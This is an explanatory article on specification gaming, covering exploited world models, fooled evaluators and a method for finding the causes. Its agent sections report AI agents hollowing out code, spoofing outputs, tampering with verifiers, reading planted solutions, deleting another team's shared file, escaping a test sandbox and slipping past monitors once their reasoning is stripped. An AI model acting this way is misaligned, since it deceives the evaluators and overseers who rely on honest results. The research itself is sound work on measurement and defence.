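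In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The network had only learned to imitate recordings, and certain movements led to situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

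The network predicted a range of possible next moments, and the program picked one at random. A setting called temperature controlled how much the choice varied. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at different temperatures and tested each one in the actual game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
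| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player moving at random survived for 210 steps on average, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned model did slightly worse than chance in the game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters did not shoot, no matter what the controller did, so dodging could not improve its score.

Raising the temperature made the learned model more random and therefore harder to exploit, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller did better in the actual game than in training. At 1.30 the learned model was so difficult that the controller learned less. Scores varied widely from game to game, so the differences among the higher temperatures are less certain than the collapse at the lower ones.

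### Why accurate models can still mislead

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of this problem that matches the definition of hackable rewards by Skalse and colleagues. It keeps the reward R fixed and compares two transition functions, P₁ and P₂. They are exploitable, relative to a reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π; P₁, R) > J(π′; P₁, R) and J(π; P₂, R) < J(π′; P₂, R)

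The robot on faulty friction fits this definition, because the faulty simulator reverses the ranking of walking and sliding.

The paper extends the main result of Skalse and colleagues from rewards to transition functions, proving that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if policies can act partly at random. But restricting the system to a finite set of policies helps less than it does with rewards, and the paper gives a counterexample in which no safe but imperfect model exists.

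Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a system can safely plan if its designers tolerate reversals up to a size ε. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for a single step, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no greater than

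H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. With ε = 1, an error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends the horizon to only 101 steps, so a model a hundred times more accurate lets the system plan about nine times as far. These are worst-case figures, and a particular model may be safe over a longer horizon.

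*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation in a system that plans over a short horizon. On a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, the learned model's predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper suggests that the short horizon and replanning after every action both helped, since replanning lets the system correct its course before errors build up.

Longer horizons are common in robotics. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Policies train inside it for 100 predicted steps at a time. Singh rebuilt the model, trained new versions on recordings its developers had released, and trained walking policies inside those versions. Singh then tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator instead of on the real robot.

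A policy trained in the developers' own model fell in 10 percent of test runs. Policies trained in three of Singh's versions fell in every run, even though their predicted returns were higher (between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07). The released recordings showed 200 seconds of walking without a single fall, so the new versions had no examples of falling to learn from. These versions predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of practice runs. The failed policies had also moved into situations far from anything in the recordings.

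More accurate predictions did not solve this. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' model and trained them further on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh had measured the models' accuracy along the paths of a policy that already walked well, while a policy in training encounters many other situations. The experiments covered one robot and one gait, with no physical hardware, so the proportion of failures may not apply elsewhere.

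### Repairing a learned model

A programmer can't fix a neural network the way they would fix collision code, because no single line makes the fireballs disappear. One remedy is to record more of the situations that the model gets wrong, but this can be expensive or dangerous, since a robot would have to fall over many times or a car would have to come close to crashing.

Many researchers instead subtract points wherever the model is uncertain, for instance where several networks trained on the same data disagree. This keeps the policy near familiar situations, but it can prevent the policy from finding good behaviour that isn't in the recordings. In another of Singh's simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each practice run as quickly as possible. The average run shrank from 228 steps to 1 over training.

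Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people which of two predicted sequences looks more physically realistic. Their example is an agent that passes through the walls of a maze because the learned model allows it. People asked which attempt does the task better might choose the one that goes through the wall, since it reaches the goal sooner, and so reinforce the error. They would reject that attempt if asked which is more realistic.

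The method collects judgements mainly where the model is uncertain. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. But the experiments used simple games, and in at least some of them a program replaced the human judges. A model learned from such judgements alone needed around a million of them to match one learned from 1,000 recorded moves.

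Similar problems now affect robots that follow spoken or written instructions and practise in predicted video. *WoVR* (2026) describes predicted videos that look plausible but break the laws of physics, so the robot appears to have succeeded when it has not. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to the sections of video that its detector judges least reliable. Both report better policies as a result.

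Singh found that a promising way to test a model before training a policy in it is to take a policy already known to walk, run it in the model and see whether it still walks. This test was much better than short-range prediction error at ranking 19 related models by the quality of the policies they produced. But it requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

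### Leaving the simulator

The gain from a simulator bug usually disappears in the real world, where the bug doesn't exist. Real water doesn't give energy to a twitching fin, and a real aircraft carrier's cable doesn't stop pulling when the force gets too large. Worse, a policy that relied on the bug may never have learned the task. Ha and Schmidhuber's low-temperature controllers never learned to dodge fireballs because none appeared in their simulation.

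The loss may be partial. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that when robots practised in video predicted by a model, some policies partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the model but made no sense in reality. The paper suggests that a policy can learn false lessons alongside useful ones. Some of the false lessons may do little harm because the real robot never encounters the situations where they apply, while others gradually lower its success rate.

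Any inaccurate simulator can produce a policy that works less well in reality, so a lower score outside the simulator doesn't prove that the policy exploited a bug. Comparing several policies gives stronger evidence. If those with the highest simulated scores do worst in reality, as in Singh's first comparison, the optimizer probably selected policies that benefited from the simulator's errors.

Engineers can make the reward from exploiting a simulator bug less reliable by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomization. They might change the friction, masses or motor delays from one run to the next. A trick that needs one exact friction value then fails in most runs, while an ordinary walk may succeed in nearly all of them. This works less well against a fault that every version of the simulator shares, such as a missing boundary.

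Training on a physical robot avoids simulator errors. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a four-legged robot built for such research, reports that policies exploited simulator inaccuracies in early tests. But physical training wears out the equipment, and the robot gradually made holes in its feet. The surroundings can also offer shortcuts. An algorithm evolving an oscillator on a real circuit board instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

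A program that exploits a bug in a video game may never have to work outside that game, so it can keep what it gains. An algorithm that found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert scored nearly a million points in the game itself. The robots in NERO that learned to walk up walls would have kept their advantage if the developers had released the game without a fix.

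## Cases where the evaluator was fooled

An evaluator can give a wrong result even when the objective is sensible and the environment works properly. It may check too little or misread what it checks, or the optimizer may alter the evaluator or its reference data.

Suppose a behaviour produces a result x. The evaluator collects evidence e(x), compares it with reference data k, such as a file of correct answers, and returns a score V(e(x), k). If a good result and a bad one produce the same evidence, the evaluator checks too little, and changing V cannot help. If the evidence differs but V gives both results full marks, the evaluator misreads it. Tampering changes e, k or V, so the score no longer depends on the result in the way the designers specified.

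### GenProg

GenProg, a program-repair system, produced an example of each failure. Its fitness function usually counts the tests a candidate program passes. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to submit a program that does nothing.

MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, so a program that always returned 1, 1, 1 would also have passed.

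In another project, researchers limited the processor time each candidate program could use, to stop runaway calculations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program calculates nothing, so these programs stayed within the limit but would never finish. The meter was accurate, but the researchers were using low processor time as a sign that a program was under control. One could also say that they limited the wrong quantity, which would make this a faulty objective.

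After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, but when the researchers inspected the programs, they were still broken. One program had tampered with the test by deleting the answer files, and with the files gone, the test function gave perfect scores to all the other candidates too.

The empty-list trick helps only a program that uses it, whereas the deletion also raised the scores of programs that had done nothing unusual. Reading one of those programs would not explain its score. Because every candidate had the same score, the algorithm could not select among them.

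Lehman and colleagues report that in all three projects, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually led GenProg to repair programs properly.

### A hand in front of the ball

People can misread evidence too. Krakovna and colleagues mention a robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball from human feedback. The people judging it watched through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding it.

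The trick works because a camera image does not record distance directly. A simple camera shows a point x metres to the side and z metres away at a position proportional to x/z. A hand 0.1 metres to the side and 1 metre away therefore appears in the same place as a ball 0.2 metres to the side and 2 metres away. The image contained too little evidence to show how far the hand was from the ball, and the judges guessed wrong. A second camera to one side would have shown the space between them.

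The hand could learn this without any concept of a judge, because training made approved movements more likely and the judge approved when the hand hovered in the right place. Formal models of corrupted reward treat this case and the deleted answer files the same way, since the observed reward differs from the true reward in both.

### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete inside a computer, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. But the organisms could also evolve to perform certain tasks that made their code run faster. This let them copy themselves faster, which made the effect of robustness hard to isolate.

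Ofria therefore tried to remove every mutation that increased the copying rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The test measured their behaviour correctly, but only under conditions they could distinguish from normal life.

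Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability p on each occasion, and the test covers one occasion. It passes with probability 1 − p, and afterwards gains from the task on a fraction p of occasions. Its expected gain is proportional to

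p(1 − p)

which is zero for an organism that always or never performs the task and highest at p = ½. Lehman and colleagues also use one half in their example.

In the repair that worked, the system tracked copying rates along each line of descent instead of relying on a separate test. It removed, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

A test can also be fooled when its correct answers follow a pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

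### Fuzzing a checker before training

Many developers train language models on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with a known answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests these scoring programs before training starts. It uses fuzzing, which finds software faults by feeding a program many awkward inputs.

The study generates answers known to be right or wrong, most of them wrong in a specific way. It runs each answer through an ordinary checker and a stricter one, and records where the two disagree. The most important error for specification gaming is the false positive, when a checker accepts a wrong answer.

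The ordinary checkers in this experiment contained deliberate but realistic mistakes. The mathematics checker accepted an answer if the first number in it was right, even if the final answer was wrong. It accepted 83 percent of wrong answers. A checker for structured requests to other software, such as scheduling a meeting, looked only for the required fields and accepted 87 percent of wrong answers. The code checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It passed 56 percent of wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong answers.

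Eliminating false acceptances sometimes took many steps. In one comparison, the checker for software requests accepted 437 of 500 wrong requests. Checking the name of the requested tool reduced this to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Three more rules, on extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text, removed the rest.

The study then let a simple search algorithm optimize against the mathematics checkers. When the algorithm trained on the faulty checker, its average reward was 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15 percent of its answers. When it trained on the strict checker instead, its average reward fell to 0.76 and the share of answers that passed rose to 76 percent. The algorithm chose from a fixed set of answer templates, so these figures do not predict what would happen with a large language model.

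Fuzzing also showed that an existing open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but the response did not present it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on what format the designers require. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it failed to interpret 24 of 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify.

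A low false-positive rate can be misleading. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong software requests, but only because it could not interpret any of them.

### Terminal Wrench

Language-model agents work in environments with far more opportunities to fool an evaluator. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks in which an agent types commands into a computer to write programs, set up services or train models. Each task has its own verifier, a set of automatic tests that check whether the agent succeeded.

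The researchers screened 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. They added an instruction to each prompt asking the agent to get past the verifier without doing the task properly. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 suspect tasks, and a second round with more attempts confirmed that 331 were hackable, or 18 percent of those screened. A language model classified the runs, and people checked a sample.

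The agents were told to look for hacks, so the 18 percent shows how weak the verifiers were, not how often agents would exploit them unprompted. In the second round, three models made 6,289 attempts, of which 3,632 were successful hacks and 1,216 were legitimate solutions. The rest earned no reward. Despite the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163.

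Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into 11 categories, and one run can belong to several. The last column below relates each category to the three ways an evaluator can fail.

| Category | Runs | What the agent did | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed the tests with code that had no real logic | Checks too little |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected output instead of computing it | Checks too little |
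| Constraint loophole | 849 | Met the letter of the instructions but not their intent | None; the objective was wrong |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the verifier's code or the answers | Checks too little |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or changed system tools or library code | Tampering |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass | Checks too little |
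| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | Changed data that it shared with other programs | Tampering |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Added unused code to satisfy an automatic scan | Misreads |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulated timers, counters or scoring | Tampering |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security while reporting compliance | Checks too little |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presented the trick as legitimate | None; this describes the agent's explanation |

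Most of these hacks needed no tampering. Hollow implementations appeared in 62 percent of them, while the three tampering categories covered at most 986 runs, or 27 percent, if no run belonged to more than one category. These proportions depend on which weaknesses the verifiers had, so they may differ on other benchmarks.

The weaknesses are in the individual tasks, not in the software that runs them all, so one patch cannot fix them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make fixing them easier. They provide a checklist for benchmark designers, based on eight recurring flaws from past incidents, and BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search a benchmark for possible hacks.

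### Planting shortcuts to see who takes them

To measure how often agents cheat unprompted, researchers need a reliable way to recognize cheating. Reading long records of an agent's actions takes time, and a language model reading them can make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead plants a shortcut in the environment and has a program record whether the agent uses it.

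They first did this with 21 text-based games and 12 models. Each model played series of three games, and a series counted as hacked if the model took at least one shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | Average share of series hacked |
|---|---|
| A hidden file containing the answer | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| A file revealing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A file that lets the agent change what the opponent reads | 3.8% |

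Only the hidden answer resembles an evaluator exploit. The bug is a fault in the environment, and the last two shortcuts give the agent an unfair advantage over its opponent without changing how the game decides the winner. The overall average of 17.2 percent therefore mixes different kinds of fault. Models differed in which shortcuts they took. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28 percent of series, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer in 56.3 percent and exploited the bug in 32 percent.

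In further experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues found that harder games usually led to more hacking. Telling the agents not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Telling them they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this threat. In series of ten Wordle games, in which three models remembered earlier games, an agent that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

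In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could reach, as if left there by accident, and logged every time the agent opened them. They also varied how much the prompt revealed about the shortcut.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks when the prompt gave no warning. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9 percent, and a warning about an information leak reduced it to 5.7 percent. When the prompt forbade opening solutions or tests, the rate was zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general warning raised the rate from 47.7 to 59.8 percent, and the model still opened the files in 16.3 percent of tasks when the prompt named the forbidden folder.

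The general warning is the most realistic condition, because designers who know about a particular leak can close it. A precise ban can also leave a loophole. In one run, the model GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files did not forbid running them.

These rates are lower bounds on hacking because the log records only when agents opened the planted files, not whether they used other tricks. However, opening the files was not always clearly wrong. A note in the folder explained that it held reference solutions and tests for validating the tasks, but did not forbid reading them. When the prompt contained no warning, an agent might reasonably have treated the folder as part of the project. In one such case, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

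A copied solution also differs from GenProg's empty list because the program may work. If it does, the test results are accurate about the program but misleading about whether the agent could have written it.

The measured rate also depends heavily on which shortcut is available. The same research team tested four of its models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by writing code specially for the tests. The models did this in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. In EvilGenie, a set of programming problems in which agents can edit the tests or write the expected answers into their code, the models hacked at most 2 percent of the time.

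Prompts had a similar partial effect in cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models for behaviour such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the evaluation system. When the prompt did not forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. The strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. In the remaining cases of cheating, agents relied less on web searches and more on probing the evaluation system. Four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

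### Gray Swan's rates in December 2026

The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent.

At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain, but that uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

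These rates cover all three kinds of behaviour that Faisal counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Only the scenarios about tampering with the scorer clearly concern a fooled evaluator.

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A meter showing the extra free space would have been correct. The agent met the stated goal but caused harm, so the fault lies in an objective that did not protect other people's files, or in the agent's disregard for a limit it should have understood.

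### Wider tests

Designers can make an evaluator harder to fool by having it check more. A sorting test can require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, which rules out the empty list. Designers can also hide some tests, so that a program written only for the visible ones fails. In a small experiment in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a checker that used visible tests and printed text accepted all 16 incorrect programs, while one with hidden tests rejected all 16 and accepted the 4 correct ones.

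*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a much smaller benefit, with hidden tests only slightly improving the detection of reward hacking. One reason for the difference may be that the 16 programs in the smaller experiment contained errors chosen in advance, whereas EvilGenie's programs came from agents working on the problems.

More tests also do not help if the optimizer can recognize them, as Ofria's organisms did. Stricter rules can reject more good answers. Adding tests after each incident covers only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

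### Isolating the evaluator

Designers can protect an evaluator by running it on a separate computer with its own copy of the answers, where the optimizer can't change either. This would have stopped GenProg's candidate from deleting the reference files. The NetHack contest's organizers took the same precaution by keeping the scoring code away from the contestants' programs.

Isolation does not prevent the hollow implementations in Terminal Wrench, because a perfectly protected test can still check too little. Isolating everything is also difficult, because a coding agent usually needs to run some tests while it works and may need the same system tools as the verifier. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent can infer the answer from nearby information without touching the evaluator.

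The barrier itself may fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Independent checks

A second evaluator can examine both the result and how the agent reached it. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking. Detection was harder in Terminal Wrench, where Bercovich and colleagues gave a monitor, GPT-5.4, different amounts of information about each run.

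The researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of legitimate runs. Given the agent's full reasoning and actions, the monitor caught 82 percent of hacks. This fell to 62 percent when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking, and to 44 percent when the monitor was given only the actions and their results. A monitor that depends on an agent describing its hacks may therefore miss many that the agent doesn't mention.

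Finding the exact step where an agent cheats is harder still. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), the 169 records of AI agents doing research in Meta's HackBench average 264 commands each, typically with just one that cheats. Researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the records and found it already present in the other 41. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cheating commands a model finds with how many of the commands it flags are actual cheating. Some models flagged many innocent commands, while others missed many cheating ones.

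When several agents work together, a trick may spread even after an evaluator correctly rejects it. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

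When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Developers who let agents share their work may therefore need to refuse to reward a rejected cheat and also remove it from the shared record.

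## How to tell the three apart, and the cases that fit more than one

The substitution test is one way to find the cause of a trick. It involves changing one part of the set-up at a time and checking whether the trick still scores at least as well as the behaviour the designers wanted. You first replace the written objective with the one the designers intended, leaving everything else alone. You then restore the written objective and do the same with the environment, and after that with the evaluator.

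The household robot earns points for reducing visible clutter. It stops earning them for hiding a cup under the table only if the objective changes. It stops earning them for forcing a mug through the cupboard wall only if the simulator makes the wall solid, and for covering the lens only if the evaluator counts the actual clutter.

In symbols, let S(π; R, P, V) be the score of behaviour π under objective R, environment P and evaluator V, and let a star mark the intended version of each. For a trick t and the wanted behaviour w, the test checks three inequalities:

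- S(t; R\*, P, V) < S(w; R\*, P, V) means the trick depended on the written objective.
- S(t; R, P\*, V) < S(w; R, P\*, V) means it depended on the environment.
- S(t; R, P, V\*) < S(w; R, P, V\*) means it depended on the evaluator.

If exactly one of these holds, the case belongs to one kind. If two hold, the trick depended on both parts, so both caused it.

Sometimes fixing one fault alone doesn't stop the behaviour, because two faults are each enough to cause it. Suppose the robot that slides 20 metres because of faulty friction, where walking covers only 5, also has a broken distance meter that reads 20 for any slide. Repairing only the friction or only the meter still leaves sliding ahead of walking, so one has to repair both together to see the cause.

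The test works only if the intended versions stay fixed. A designer who has seen the robot slide could say that the intended objective was always "cover distance, but not by sliding on faulty friction", and the same reasoning would turn every case into a wrong objective. The intended objective should be the one the designers would have defended in the world they thought they had built. Often nobody wrote that objective down, which is why the case of the arm that flipped a Lego brick stays ambiguous.

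Researchers can sometimes carry out a substitution instead of just imagining it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* mentions Countdown-Code, an environment built to separate the proxy reward from the true one. The StarCraft benchmark offers two rewards for the same battles, which helps with two of the harder cases.

### Farming shields in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in computer player, which follows hand-written rules, controls the enemy. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The aim is to win as many battles as possible.

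By default, the benchmark also rewards agents for damaging and killing enemy units. Units of one race in the game, the Protoss, have shields that recover if they aren't hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents that could have killed these enemies instead let the shields recover and then attacked again.

*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which describes a simplified copy of the benchmark, gives the reward formula. Agents earn 1 point for each point of health or shield they remove, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The program divides these points by the total of all enemy health, shields and possible bonuses, then multiplies by 20.

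Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points. A clean win is worth 750 points for health and shields, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. These 1,000 points are scaled to a reward of 20, so each point is worth 0.02. Removing one enemy's 50-point shield a second time earns another 1. If the agents kill four enemies and keep the fifth alive until time runs out, they lose 6.2 in reward from its 100 health points, the bonus for the last kill and the bonus for winning. Removing the fifth enemy's shield seven extra times earns 7, so the agents can score more by losing the battle than by winning it cleanly.

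The other reward in the benchmark gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so farming shields would earn nothing under it. Farming would also earn nothing extra in an environment where shields stayed down, so the trick depended on both the damage-based reward and the recharging shields. The evaluator counted the damage correctly.

The formula suggests that its designers expected agents to remove each point only once, since dividing by the enemy's total keeps the return between 0 and 20 only in that case. Yet regenerating shields are a normal rule of StarCraft II rather than a bug. The boat's circling in CoastRunners likewise required both a score for hitting targets and targets that reappeared.

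Dharna and colleagues write that the benchmark's designers patched the exploit. Michalski and colleagues still warn that returns can exceed 20 when health and shields regenerate, so the patch may not have removed every gain from regeneration.

### Letting the game fight

Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, described the other exploit to Dharna and colleagues. In early experiments without the extra rewards for damage, the agents' rewards were rising, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in player, which already controlled the enemy, then took over the agents' units and played both sides.

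Winning was the intended objective, and the agents' side did win, so the objective and the evaluator were both sound. The trick stops working only in an environment where leaving the area does not bring in help. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

The published benchmark also limits the game's help in another way. An idle StarCraft unit normally fires back automatically when an enemy attacks it. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their agents' units with copies that do not respond automatically, so that the agents had to discover such tactics themselves.

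Even if the researchers wanted the agents to win by their own decisions, they had no reason to write this into the objective, because in the environment they believed they had built, every victory would have come from those decisions.

The two exploits also differ in how easy they are to notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording real measures of success separately from the training reward. The share of battles won would expose agents that farm shields until time runs out, since their reward rises while their victories do not. The agents that ran away were winning, so this measure would have missed them, and the researchers found out only by watching.

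### Carbon atoms on one point

William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the algorithm used the energy this model calculated as its fitness function. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point.

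According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists were irritated and asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics. Punch's side asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could not overlap, but the algorithm then found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

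A textbook formula, the Buckingham potential, shows how a good model can fail like this. It gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first term pushes atoms apart and the second pulls them together. At ordinary distances the formula can be accurate. As r shrinks to zero, however, the repulsion rises only to A, while the attraction grows without limit, so two atoms in the same place have infinitely low energy. The physicists' model may have failed differently, but any model that people have checked only at realistic distances leaves room for this kind of error.

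The case is hard to classify because the same formula simulated how carbon behaves and was also the quantity the algorithm had to minimize. If the objective was low energy in nature, the physicists stated it correctly but their simulated physics was wrong. If the objective was a low value of this formula, then the formula was a poor proxy for real energy. Either way, the fix is to replace the formula with an energy calculation that is accurate at short distances, and the two readings differ only in whether that calculation counts as the environment or the objective.

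Another case in the same collection is easier to classify. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out what lies underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard measure in geology of how well the waves line up. The results scored very well, but an expert saw that they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with experience of such data would accept. The layouts met the written criterion, but it didn't require them to look like real geology, so the objective was wrong.

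### A crash on an infinite board

The five-in-a-row competition was the final project of a graduate course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Most students wrote programs that searched ahead through possible moves, but one entered a neural network produced by evolution. The network gave its moves as coordinates, and its output units used an exponential function so that the coordinates could cover a very wide range.

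A unit with an exponential output turns an input of 10 into e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An opponent that stored a square board that wide would need about 485 million squares. Even at one byte per square, that was far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. Evolution settled on such distant opening moves because opponents crashed and forfeited.

The distant move would have earned nothing if only five in a row had counted as a win, or if the opponents had stored only the occupied squares. The trick therefore depended on both the objective and the environment, as with the StarCraft shields, but this time the environment did contain a bug, which was in the other students' programs rather than the organizers' code. The result also followed the usual competition rule that a player that cannot continue loses. Whether the network gamed the contest at all depends on whether the course meant to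 test strategy or reliable programming.

### Phantom items and a hallucinated Oracle

Dharna and colleagues describe two cases in which a game program credited an agent with something it had not achieved. The cases therefore look almost identical, but the substitution test distinguishes them.

Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft and rewarded it for obtaining particular items. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item can appear in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it. This phantom item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The trick would fail if the game showed only real items or if the evaluator checked for a crafting event, so the case involves both a simulator bug and a fooled evaluator.

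In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent instead stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. The agent's recorded success rate was 40 percent, far higher than that of earlier methods.

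Hallucination is a deliberate part of NetHack, so the environment was working as intended. Finding the Oracle was also a reasonable objective. The only flaw was in the evaluator, which checked how a monster looked instead of what it was.

### Eleven cases

The table applies the test to these cases and to several from earlier sections. "Stops" means the trick no longer works after the substitution.

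| Trick | With the intended objective | With the intended environment | With the intended evaluator | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's tall creatures fall over to gain speed | Stops | Pays | Pays | Objective |
| Sims's swimmers twitch to gain energy | Pays | Stops | Pays | Environment |
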